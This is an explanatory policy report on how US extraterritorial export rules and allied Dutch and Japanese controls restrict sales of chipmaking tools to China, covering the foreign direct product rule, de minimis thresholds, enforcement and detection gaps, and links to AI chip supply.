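# Extraterritorial export rules and allied pressure on chip toolmakers outside US controls

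## Why controls by one country leave a gap in the supply of chipmaking tools

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to hold back China's production of advanced computer chips, largely by restricting sales of the machines used to make chips. American firms make many of these machines, but Dutch and Japanese firms make others, including the hardest to replace, and an ordinary American export ban does not cover a machine shipped from a Dutch factory. The United States has tried to close this gap by pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, and by claiming legal authority over some foreign machines.

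### What a fab does and who equips it

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Deposition tools lay down a film of material, and a coating tool spreads a light-sensitive chemical over it. A lithography machine then shines light through a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, printing it on the wafer. Etching tools cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines clean the wafer, heat it and inspect it for defects before the cycle repeats for the next layer. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which draws on sales data from the five leading toolmakers.

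TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the world market at $136.2 billion for that year and ranks ASML of the Netherlands first, with revenue of $27.5 billion. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan, take the next four places. Together, the five firms hold an estimated 80–85% of the market.

| Class of tool | What it does | Main suppliers outside China |
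|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Applies and develops the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Adds thin films of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Etching | Removes material along the pattern | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
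| Cleaning | Removes residue between steps | Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and process control | Measures layers and finds defects | KLA, Applied Materials (US) |

China's large toolmakers are Naura and AMEC. ACM Research specialises in cleaning, and SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with close links to the electronics company Huawei, sells several classes of tool. The state-owned firms SMEE and Aishengna work in lithography. Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was above 40% in etching and deposition but only 18% in lithography, and most of that was equipment for older chips and for packaging. Tom's Hardware also ranks Naura fifth in the world, ahead of KLA. TechInsights does not rank Naura fifth, and its top five is unchanged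 from the year before.

Chipmaking tools matter for artificial intelligence because they limit how many advanced chips a country can make for itself. The industry grades processors by "node", a label in nanometres (nm) that roughly tracks the size of a chip's features, and American controls target processors of 16/14 nm and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office of the US Department of Commerce that writes the export rules, justified the tool controls partly by the military uses of AI that such chips make possible. China's output of AI chips is small compared with America's. The Select Committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while it expected American companies to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States alone. Estimates of the Chinese figure vary widely. One analysis put it at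 800,000 because of a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, and projected a drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if that memory stayed scarce, so the supply of memory can limit production as well as the supply of machines for making processors.

The gap also matters to people who want international limits on AI development. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that the control regime must cover any capacity large enough to violate an agreement. They think AI chip production can be monitored because so few firms take part in it, and they would presume denial for any transfer of chipmaking tools outside the regime. A toolmaker that remains free to sell to anyone could defeat these controls by equipping chipmakers outside the regime.

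### Licences, end users and servicing

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department reviews applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban.

A licence requirement can cover either sales of an item to anyone in a country (a countrywide control) or sales to a named firm or facility (an end-user control). *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, illustrates the difference with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Under the October 2022 rules, SMIC's 14 nm plants faced a presumption of denial for any American tool that could help them. Its 28 nm plants could still buy tools used for both old and new chips, and lost access only to the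 types needed solely for advanced production.

An end-user control works only if officials know who the user is and the machine stays where it was delivered. One commenter warned the Commerce Department that Chinese fabs might resell entire production lines to military manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already need authorisation, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site helping to run the equipment. Sales to new firms that the US government has not yet listed are harder to control. The Select Committee thinks Lam Research may have shifted some sales from restricted Chinese firms to such substitutes between 2023 and 2024, though the committee did not allege that any toolmaker broke the law.

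Countrywide controls are much harder to evade, but they also affect fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Governments have therefore drawn them narrowly, which leaves a gap. For example, ASML's NXT:1980i lithography machine is useful in a 28 nm fab but can also help make 7 nm chips. At the time of the Select Committee's report, controls kept it from advanced fabs, but the rest of China could still buy it.

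A ban on new sales does not stop China from using the chipmaking tools it already has. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports a count that includes 270 ASML machines able to produce 7 nm processors. Chipmaking tools need servicing for as long as they run, which includes installation, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical help. American rules forbid US persons to service tools in restricted advanced fabs without a licence, but the Select Committee found that no ally had restricted all tools and services to such firms in a comparable way.

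### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not supply a common rule

If every country with a toolmaker applied the same controls, their effect would not depend on where a machine was built. Countries can agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, the committee Western governments used to coordinate their restrictions on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM's members agreed on the successor in December 1995, by which time they wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The arrangement keeps lists of weapons and of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods with military uses, which its members then control under their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and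 Russia. China is not a member.

A new item goes on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list only if all 42 members agree. The members hold one plenary meeting a year, and CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that an addition can take up to three years. There is no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's vote. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the list, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025. The changes the plenary chair highlighted that year covered items such as lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites.

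Removing Russia would not solve the problem, though. CSIS reports that European governments have been wary of any new regime that openly targets China, for fear of losing trade and investment.

The deadlock mattered more because allies' export laws relied on Wassenaar's dual-use list. The American chip industry's trade association told the US government that its partners' controls on chip-specific items all fell within that list, apart from some South Korean and Taiwanese rules on outbound investment (SIA 2022). Those partners also had no general power to block sales of unlisted goods to a customer that worried them, except over weapons proliferation. An ally that wanted to copy the US controls of October 2022 might therefore have had to change its own rules first. Many companies told the Commerce Department that it should have obtained Wassenaar's approval before acting. The department's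 Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the matter was too urgent, and described its controls as "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption."

Governments have since found ways around the veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that some policymakers and experts favour coordination among smaller groups of like-minded states. Something similar has emerged piecemeal. Several countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, put national controls on advanced chip technology in 2024. In September 2025 the European Commission adopted a list that went beyond what the regimes had agreed unanimously, to cover risks that EU member states had endorsed, according to the University of Liège (2025). The next update, described in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), added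 some chipmaking tools, including single-wafer cleaning equipment. These national and European rules are separate but similar. No member is bound to keep them in step with Washington's, and sales get through where the rules differ.

### How a ban by one country leaks

A wafer has to pass through every step, so a fab can produce no more than its scarcest class of tool allows. If c₁ is the number of wafers a month that its lithography machines can handle, c₂ the number for its etchers, and so on through n steps, then

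output = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

A hypothetical Chinese fab plans to process 10,000 wafers a month. It needs twenty etchers, which both an American and a Japanese firm sell, and two inspection machines, which only an American firm makes. If the United States bans exports of the American etchers, the fab buys twenty from Japan, perhaps waits a few months longer, and still reaches 10,000 wafers. The American firm loses twenty sales to its Japanese rival, and China has about as many chips as it would have had without the ban. If the United States instead bans exports of the two inspection machines, the fab can still buy etchers, but it has no inspection capacity and therefore no output.

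Real cases fall between these extremes, since a substitute may be slower or less precise. Whether a tool has a substitute is also often disputed. CSIS describes the 11 types of equipment that the United States controlled countrywide in October 2022 as having no foreign alternative, but companies disputed this for some of them in comments to Commerce. Commerce narrowed one entry after a commenter pointed out that it covered tungsten deposition tools of a kind used for more than two decades.

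An export ban can also end a monopoly by drawing in foreign competitors. Before 2022, Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to spend billions of dollars developing rivals to machines that American companies already sold well. An American withdrawal would have left the Chinese market to them, encouraging them to supply replacements, which the industry calls backfilling. CSIS judged that China, working alone, would probably need decades to replace the American tools, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have had it "back up and running in as little as a year or two."

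The Select Committee found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers, which is consistent with the etcher example. The increase is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because China's total purchases from the five toolmakers rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, and foreign firms would have sold more in such a fast-growing market even without the controls. Some of the lost business also went to Chinese suppliers, which TechInsights says gained where foreign ones pulled back.

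A ban on sales by American companies would have the least effect in lithography, because none of them sells lithography machines for advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for the main types in 2019, according to CSIS. Only ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and no EUV machine has ever gone to China. The next most advanced type, immersion DUV, projects deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and can reach 7 nm if the fab exposes the same layer several times. Tom's Hardware estimates ASML's share of immersion machines at 98.7%. ASML delivers roughly 130 of them in a typical year, while Chinese manufacturers planned about five for 2026, for testing rather than volume production.

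The Dutch government can keep c₁ in the formula low almost by itself, and the US government cannot do so without Dutch cooperation. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in etching, deposition and cleaning tools, so the Japanese government decides whether many American bans have any effect.

The United States can try to persuade the supplier's government that the sales endanger its country too, and leave that government to act under its own law. It can also bargain, using rewards or threats. In September 2024, for example, the Commerce Department began to exempt countries with equivalent controls from certain American licence requirements. Or it can claim authority over the foreign product, as it does through the foreign direct product rule, on the ground that American technology helped to make the machine or the chips inside it. The Select Committee would try diplomacy with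 the Netherlands and Japan first and use the rule if they refused, so the two governments would negotiate knowing that the rule could follow.

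## How American law reaches a machine made abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for commercial and dual-use goods, work in two steps. The first determines whether an item is "subject to" the regulations, meaning that the United States claims authority over it. The second determines whether a particular sale needs a licence, and many sales do not. A Dutch lithography machine can therefore be subject to the regulations and still go to China without an American licence. This has been true of some ASML machines since December 2024.

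### Four routes to American authority

Anything in the United States is subject to the regulations, even if it is only passing through an American port. Goods of American origin stay subject to them wherever they go, so a dealer in Singapore who resells a used American etcher to a Chinese fab may need a licence from Washington. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) divides the remaining claims, over goods made abroad, into two kinds. The first can cover foreign products that contain American parts. The second, the direct product rule, can apply to goods that contain nothing American and never enter the United States.

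The de minimis rule follows the part. It depends on a ratio:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished item

For China and most other destinations, Commerce claims authority over a foreign-made machine when controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. "Controlled" content means parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own, so ordinary American cables and fasteners usually don't count. For example, a Dutch scanner (a lithography machine) might sell for $60 million and contain a $6 million American light source and $3 million of other controlled American parts. Its controlled American share is 15%, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not cover its sale to China. Commerce can also set the limit at zero for chosen goods, which gives it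 authority over any that contain a controlled American part.

### What the direct product rule tests

The direct product rule is a family of rules that numbered twelve by December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024). Each combines a test of the American input with a test of where the item is going or who will receive it, and most add a test of what the item is. Commerce claims authority over a foreign item only if it meets every test in at least one of the rules.

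A foreign item can meet the input test in two ways. It can be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it, as when a foreign firm builds an etcher from controlled American designs. It can also come from a factory whose "major component" is itself such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

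Under the factory route, if a Taiwanese fab etches wafers on a machine designed with specified American technology, the chips meet the input test, even if the machine was built in Malaysia. The chips need not contain an American part, and no American need be involved in the sale. Teter's critical legal study *Out of Control* compares this to contamination and concludes that the input test is a weak limit. That seems right for chips, since few fabs run without American equipment, so most of the limits on the rule's reach come from the other tests.

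The product test relies on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Codes beginning with 3B cover equipment for making electronics, including chipmaking tools. The destination test may name countries or particular firms. The firms appear on the Entity List, Commerce's register of organisations it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. A numbered footnote beside a firm's name shows which direct product rule applies to it. The versions aimed at chips and chipmaking tools apply only if the seller also has "knowledge" of the destination or customer, which includes having reason to know.

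### From the 1959 rule to the controls of 2023

The United States adopted the first direct product rule in 1959 to stop sensitive military technology from reaching Cold War adversaries through factories abroad. Its narrow descendant is still in force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the conditions. The American technology must be sensitive enough that its recipient would normally have to give a written assurance about where it will go. The foreign product must itself be under national security controls, and it must be going to one of a specified group of countries.

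In 2020 Commerce wrote a version of the rule for Huawei that dropped the product test. Voetelink notes that this was the first direct product rule to target a particular business and the first to cover less sensitive goods. It applied to any item that passed the input test if Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the transaction, or would use the item in something it made or ordered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, gives an example from chipmaking. If a wafer maker knows that Huawei is a party to the sale of the finished chip, it needs a licence even to send the unfinished wafer to another manufacturer for completion.

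By then the direct product rules were split between a list of general prohibitions and a footnote to the Entity List. In February 2022 Commerce gathered them into section 734.9, in the part of the regulations that defines their scope. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2022), Commerce wanted to make clear that the rules determine whether it has authority over an item, separately from whether the item needs a licence. Later that month, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Commerce applied the same kind of rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, and then for Belarus.

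The chip controls of October 2022 added a rule for advanced chips, one for supercomputers, and a broader Entity List rule. Under the chip rule, a foundry in Taiwan that used American tools could need an American licence to make an advanced AI processor for a Chinese customer. Commerce also restricted American chipmaking tools that month but wrote no direct product rule for foreign ones, so American authority did not cover a Dutch scanner or a Japanese etcher unless it applied on other grounds.

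In October 2023 Commerce opened such a route for one class of machine by setting the de minimis limit at zero for ASML's less advanced immersion DUV scanners, including the NXT:1980i, when they were to be used to make advanced processors. The $6 million light source in the example above, which fell below the 25% limit, was now enough to bring the scanner under US rules. But the zero limit did not apply if the country that first exported the machine had put it on its own control list. Commerce noted that Japan had already listed immersion lithography equipment in July 2023.

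| Direct product rule | Foreign item it covers | Destination or recipient |
|---|---|---|
| National security rule (from 1959) | Items under national security controls | China, Russia and other specified countries |
| Huawei rule (2020) | Any item | Huawei and listed affiliates |
| Advanced chip rule (2022) | Specified advanced chips and computers | China at first, later more countries |
| Supercomputer rule (2022) | Any item | Supercomputers in China |
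| Tool rule (2024) | Tools specific to advanced chips | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Footnote 5 rule (2024) | A wider range of chipmaking tools | Firms marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List |

### The two rules of December 2024

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that Chinese firms of concern had kept buying foreign chipmaking tools that depended on American technology, or on chips made with it. Commerce responded with two rules, a countrywide control and an end-user control.

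The tool rule covers machines that Commerce considers specific to advanced chips, including EUV lithography systems, the newer immersion DUV scanners and certain etching and deposition tools. It applies to any buyer in China.

The Footnote 5 rule covers more kinds of tool but fewer buyers. Its list includes machines that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. Commerce thought these machines did not justify a countrywide control. The rule applies to a sale if a Footnote 5 firm is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, or if the tool will go into equipment that such a firm produces or orders. According to Teter, over a dozen chip fabs are subject to the Entity List versions of the direct product rule. Teter also describes Footnote 5 as covering products of every kind, including cars and games consoles. That description fits the Huawei rule, but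 the text of Footnote 5 covers only listed categories of chipmaking equipment.

The package also loosened controls on seven types of equipment, including some etching, annealing and cleaning tools. Commerce moved them from the countrywide list to the narrower one, so American toolmakers could sell them more freely to Chinese fabs that made only older chips.

The input test extended American authority the most. Under both new rules, a tool meets the test if it contains anything made in a factory with American-derived equipment, and the rules specify that a single chip is enough. Chipmaking tools contain many chips, which run their motors, sensors and controls. After studying supply-chain data, Commerce concluded that American equipment was common enough in chip factories to presume that every chip had been made with some of it. A chip inside a covered tool is therefore a "red flag", a warning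 sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead.

A toolmaker could in principle rebut the presumption, but it would have to trace its chips through fabrication, packaging and testing, because American-derived equipment at any of these stages can bring a chip under the rule. Using chips made in the United States would not help, since Commerce also set the de minimis limit at zero for covered tools that contain one. In practice, almost any modern chipmaking tool meets the input test.

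Commerce then exempted the most important sellers. A supplement to the regulations lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Under the tool rule, a company located in one of these countries can ship to China without an American licence unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Footnote 5 rule has a similar exemption that depends more on where the shipment starts.

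The exemption removes the need for a licence under the tool rule, but the machine remains subject to American regulations. Commerce said it exempted these governments because they belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority" to control the tools, but the text sets no conditions and does not require them to use that authority. Countries outside the list can get a similar exemption from the tool rule only by adopting equivalent controls, which Commerce defines as putting the tool on their own control list and applying the same licence review policy.

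The exemption is valuable to the Dutch government but not secure. Commerce can remove a country quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, lets it change them without advance notice or public comment. Congress could also force a change. The MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their controls, was still a proposal in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*.

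Commerce expected the December 2024 package, which also restricted high-bandwidth memory, to add only 75 licence applications a year. A number this small would make sense if the exemptions covered the main foreign toolmakers and other sellers rarely applied for licences they were unlikely to get.

### One Dutch scanner, tested against each rule

Suppose ASML assembles an NXT:1980i scanner in the Netherlands with a light source from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, and ships it directly to China. The scanner is not of American origin and never enters the United States. Its American share is 15%, as in the earlier example, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not apply.

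If the buyer is an unlisted Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips, the other routes to American jurisdiction also fail. The zero limit of 2023 applies only to scanners destined for advanced chips. The scanner meets the input test in both 2024 rules because it contains chips, but it fails the product test in the tool rule because Commerce placed this class of machine on the narrower list. It is on the Footnote 5 product list, but this buyer is not a Footnote 5 firm. The sale would therefore be outside American authority even if the Netherlands were removed from the list of exempt countries.

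Now suppose the buyer is a Footnote 5 firm making 7 nm chips. The 2023 zero limit does not apply, because the Netherlands put this class of scanner on its own control list in September 2024. The Footnote 5 rule does apply, because the sale meets its input, product and destination tests, so the scanner is subject to American regulations. ASML is still exempt from the American licence requirement because it is a Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands. Without that exemption, it would need a licence unless the Dutch controls were equivalent. Even though both governments list the machine, their controls might not count as equivalent if the Dutch were more willing to approve sales.

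A newer immersion scanner passes the product test in the tool rule, so Commerce's authority over it no longer depends on who the Chinese buyer is.

| Sale by ASML from the Netherlands | With the exemption | Without the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i to an unlisted fab making 28 nm chips | Outside American authority | Outside American authority |
| NXT:1980i to a Footnote 5 fab making 7 nm chips | Subject to US rules, no US licence needed | US licence needed unless Dutch controls are equivalent |
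| Newer immersion scanner to any Chinese fab | Subject to US rules, no US licence needed | US licence needed unless Dutch controls are equivalent |

ASML may need a Dutch licence for any of these sales, whatever American law requires.

The American light source counted under the zero de minimis limit of 2023, but under the 2024 rules the scanner's ordinary control chips are enough to bring the machine under American law. The results in the table would be the same if ASML bought its light source in Japan.

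However, whether a licence is needed can depend on the route of the shipment. ASML, though Dutch, would need an American licence to send the NXT:1980i to the Footnote 5 firm from a warehouse in Taiwan. Commerce would also require a licence if the firm bought the machine second-hand from another Chinese fab, even though the buyer, the seller and the machine would all be in China.

### Components, spare parts and American staff

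Commerce can also restrict what a foreign toolmaker needs from the United States. A Cymer light source installed in a Dutch scanner is a component of a foreign product and counts towards its American share, but a replacement shipped separately is an American product. The replacement remains subject to the regulations even if ASML stores it in the Netherlands for years, and the 33-country exemption does not cover it because that exemption applies only to foreign-made tools. ASML could therefore sell a scanner to a listed fab without an American licence but later need a licence to replace its light source.

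Commerce can also use software controls to restrict machines already in China. The December 2024 package clarified that a licence key, the code that unlocks a program or machine, falls under the same controls as what it unlocks. If Commerce adds a fab to the Entity List after the fab has bought American software, the supplier may need a licence from Commerce to renew the key. Commerce also restricted equipment, software and technology that improve the productivity of controlled DUV scanners, since China could otherwise raise its output by upgrading its existing machines.

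Another set of controls covers parts for China's own toolmakers. A company needs a licence to send them any item on the Commerce Control List for use in developing or producing chipmaking tools, even if the item first goes into an assembly in a third country. Because American and allied firms also have components made in China, Commerce gave them a temporary licence, set to expire on 31 December 2026, for some less sensitive items.

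US persons need a licence to support shipments to China of the most advanced classes of tool, even when the tool is not subject to American regulations. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. If a foreign firm built an advanced etcher without any American technology, its American engineers could still be barred from helping to deliver or service it.

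The restriction on American workers constrains ASML and Tokyo Electron less than it constrains Chinese toolmakers that want to hire American engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised it in October 2023 so that it would not unduly hinder Americans working for companies based in closely allied countries. Commerce could tighten it again, but that would disrupt allied companies well beyond their business in China.

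### Why a foreign firm obeys

American officials cannot seize a machine in a Dutch factory, and it is disputed whether international law permits the US claim to jurisdiction over it. A large toolmaker still has strong reasons to comply. The 2018 Act allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $120 million for the scanner in the example. Wilful violations are crimes for which employees can go to prison.

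Commerce can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from receiving goods subject to American export regulations. A denial order against ASML would cut it off from Cymer's American-made light sources, which it needs to supply customers everywhere. ASML also employs thousands of people in the United States and lists its shares on Nasdaq, so it has staff and assets within reach of American courts.

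The leading example of enforcement is the case against Seagate, a hard disk drive maker. In April 2023 Commerce fined the company $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives after the 2020 rule took effect. Seagate made the drives abroad, but with equipment that brought them under the rule. Its two main rivals had stopped selling to Huawei, while Seagate continued until September 2021. The settlement also included a five-year denial order, which Commerce suspended on condition that Seagate complied.

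The Seagate case shows that Commerce will punish a company for misjudging the input test, even when the product is an ordinary hard drive. It shows less about how Commerce would treat a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, because Seagate, though incorporated in Ireland, is run from California, and no allied government had exempted or defended its sales. A fine is a more credible threat against ASML than a full denial order, because cutting ASML off would also harm the United States. Intel and the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung depend on its machines. A small supplier with no American customers, staff or components has less to fear from either penalty.

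### Where detection is weak

A new immersion scanner is hard to hide. ASML delivers few of them each year, and its own engineers install them. The Commerce Department can learn of most sales from company records and allied governments, and the machine's size makes it difficult to smuggle.

Detection is much harder when the violation depends on who really controls the buyer. The 2024 rules apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that a restricted customer is involved, so a buyer who conceals the connection may also protect the seller. Commerce's red flags include a new firm that shares managers or senior engineers with a listed one, or that orders a tool the supplier originally customised for a listed customer. Another is a fab that claims to make older chips but is connected by a bridge or tunnel to a building that makes advanced ones. Suppliers must investigate these signs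 themselves, and they lose the sale if they find a problem.

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that Commerce has not named. In September 2025, Commerce issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. Teter estimates it would cover tens of thousands of companies. That November, Commerce suspended the rule for a year as part of a deal with China.

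Verification after delivery is even weaker. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a fab in China, so they rely heavily on what suppliers report. One licence exception, for restricted fabs that make only older chips, requires closer monitoring. The exporter must notify Commerce 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. When Commerce created the exception, only one listed firm was eligible for it.

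Spare parts are easier to divert than scanners, and even the toolmaker may not know the origin of a control chip several suppliers back. Commerce offers a model certificate for suppliers to confirm that an item could fall under a direct product rule, but signing is voluntary and Commerce does not treat the certificate as sufficient on its own. Transfers within China are probably the hardest to police. If one Chinese fab sells a used NXT:1980i to another that is on the list, Commerce may not hear of the sale until someone asks ASML to service the machine at its new location.

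## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict tool sales

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their chipmaking tools in stages between 2019 and 2025, each under its own law and under American pressure. Their regulations are public, so the date and scope of each rule are certain. The negotiations behind them are less clear, because the three governments published no agreement and most accounts come from unnamed officials.

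### The EUV licence that the Dutch let lapse

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the Trump administration tried to stop the delivery. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2020 that American officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale, but an audit found too little American content in the machine for the de minimis rule to apply. The officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch, and raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte when he visited the White House in July 2019.

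The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the machine never shipped. CSIS also dates the end of Dutch EUV licences for China to 2019. The government needed no new regulation because the Wassenaar list already covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. ASML therefore had to apply for a licence, and the government could withhold it.

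Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nm and fell outside the list. In 2021, well before the controls of October 2022, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, publicly recommended working with the Dutch and Japanese governments towards a presumption of denial for export licences for both EUV and immersion machines. The two governments would have to write new rules to follow that advice.

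### What the understanding of January 2023 contained

The Biden administration consulted its allies before October 2022 but imposed its controls alone. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chip companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. In December 2022, Commerce put SMEE, the Chinese lithography firm, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, presumably because it would slow a Chinese rival that might otherwise take their customers.

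In late January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal, though some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word because some details were unsettled. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and keep their companies from supplying the tools that American firms could no longer sell there. All three governments kept quiet about the other terms, probably hoping to reduce Chinese retaliation.

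CSIS tried to infer the other terms from American policy and Dutch law. Judging by the regulations that followed, it was broadly right that the cutoff would be immersion lithography. It also expected the Netherlands and Japan to copy the American practice of treating Chinese-owned fabs more strictly than foreign-owned ones in China, but neither country's regulation made that distinction.

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, predicted the gaps in the deal more accurately. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes his testimony to a Senate committee in February 2023, before either ally had published a rule. Wolf said the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who supported advanced chipmaking in China. It would include no end-user controls like the Entity List's, and no controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking tools. Dutch and Japanese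 companies would therefore remain free to supply goods and services that their American competitors could not.

### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed its rule on 31 March 2023 and issued it on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July. The rule raised the number of chipmaking tool categories that need an export licence from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). Of the 23 new categories, eleven cover deposition, four lithography, three etching, three cleaning, one annealing and one inspection. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* called the range broader than expected and counted about ten affected companies, including Tokyo Electron.

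Most of the categories are narrow. One covers wet etching machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The entry for lithography machines is much wider. It applies to scanners with a light source of 193 nm or more if their calculated resolution is 45 nm or less, where

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of 36 nm, so they need a licence. A dry DUV machine, which has no water under the lens, might have an aperture of 0.93. Its resolution is then 52 nm, and it is not covered by the entry. Japan brought immersion machines under control by using a factor of 0.25 in the formula instead of the Wassenaar list's 0.35. With the Wassenaar factor, the immersion machine has a resolution of 50 nm, just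 above the 45 nm limit.

Japan's rule does not mention China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which introduces a translation of the regulations, stresses that they apply whatever the destination. However, the licensing requirements vary by destination. For trusted destinations, Japanese exporters can use bulk licences that cover many shipments. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that for China they can get only a bulk licence limited to an established customer, and otherwise need a separate licence for each export. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) counts 42 countries and regions with the simpler procedure, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Its headline describes the rule as written with exports to China in mind.

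Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, said that Japan's move was not a ban and was not coordinated with the United States. The first claim fits the text of the rule, and Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. The claim about coordination is hard to accept at face value. CISTEC, a Japanese export control association, reports in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) that the ministry proposed the rule after exchanging views with allies and gaining their understanding. The same document summarises Nishimura's own explanation, which cites other countries' latest export controls as one reason for the rule. Nakagawa and colleagues, lawyers who advise exporters, state that Washington had asked for it. Nishimura may have meant only that Japan had made the decision itself.

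### Where the Dutch drew the line

The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023. ASML said at the time that it expected no material effect on its financial outlook for the year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch government updates export controls*. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published the rule on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September.

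The Dutch list was much shorter than the Japanese list. Besides lithography machines, it covered three kinds of deposition tool, which mattered to another Dutch toolmaker, ASM. It also covered EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the patterned plate, and the equipment for making them. The licence requirement extended to specially designed parts, and to the software and technology needed to develop, produce or use the listed tools.

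The Dutch and Japanese lists use the same resolution formula for scanners, with a factor of 0.25 and a limit of 45 nm. Both also cover deposition tools that fill gaps less than 25 nm wide with an insulator whose dielectric constant is below 3.3. Two governments working alone would be unlikely to write such similar specifications, so the texts are better evidence of coordination than the ministers' statements.

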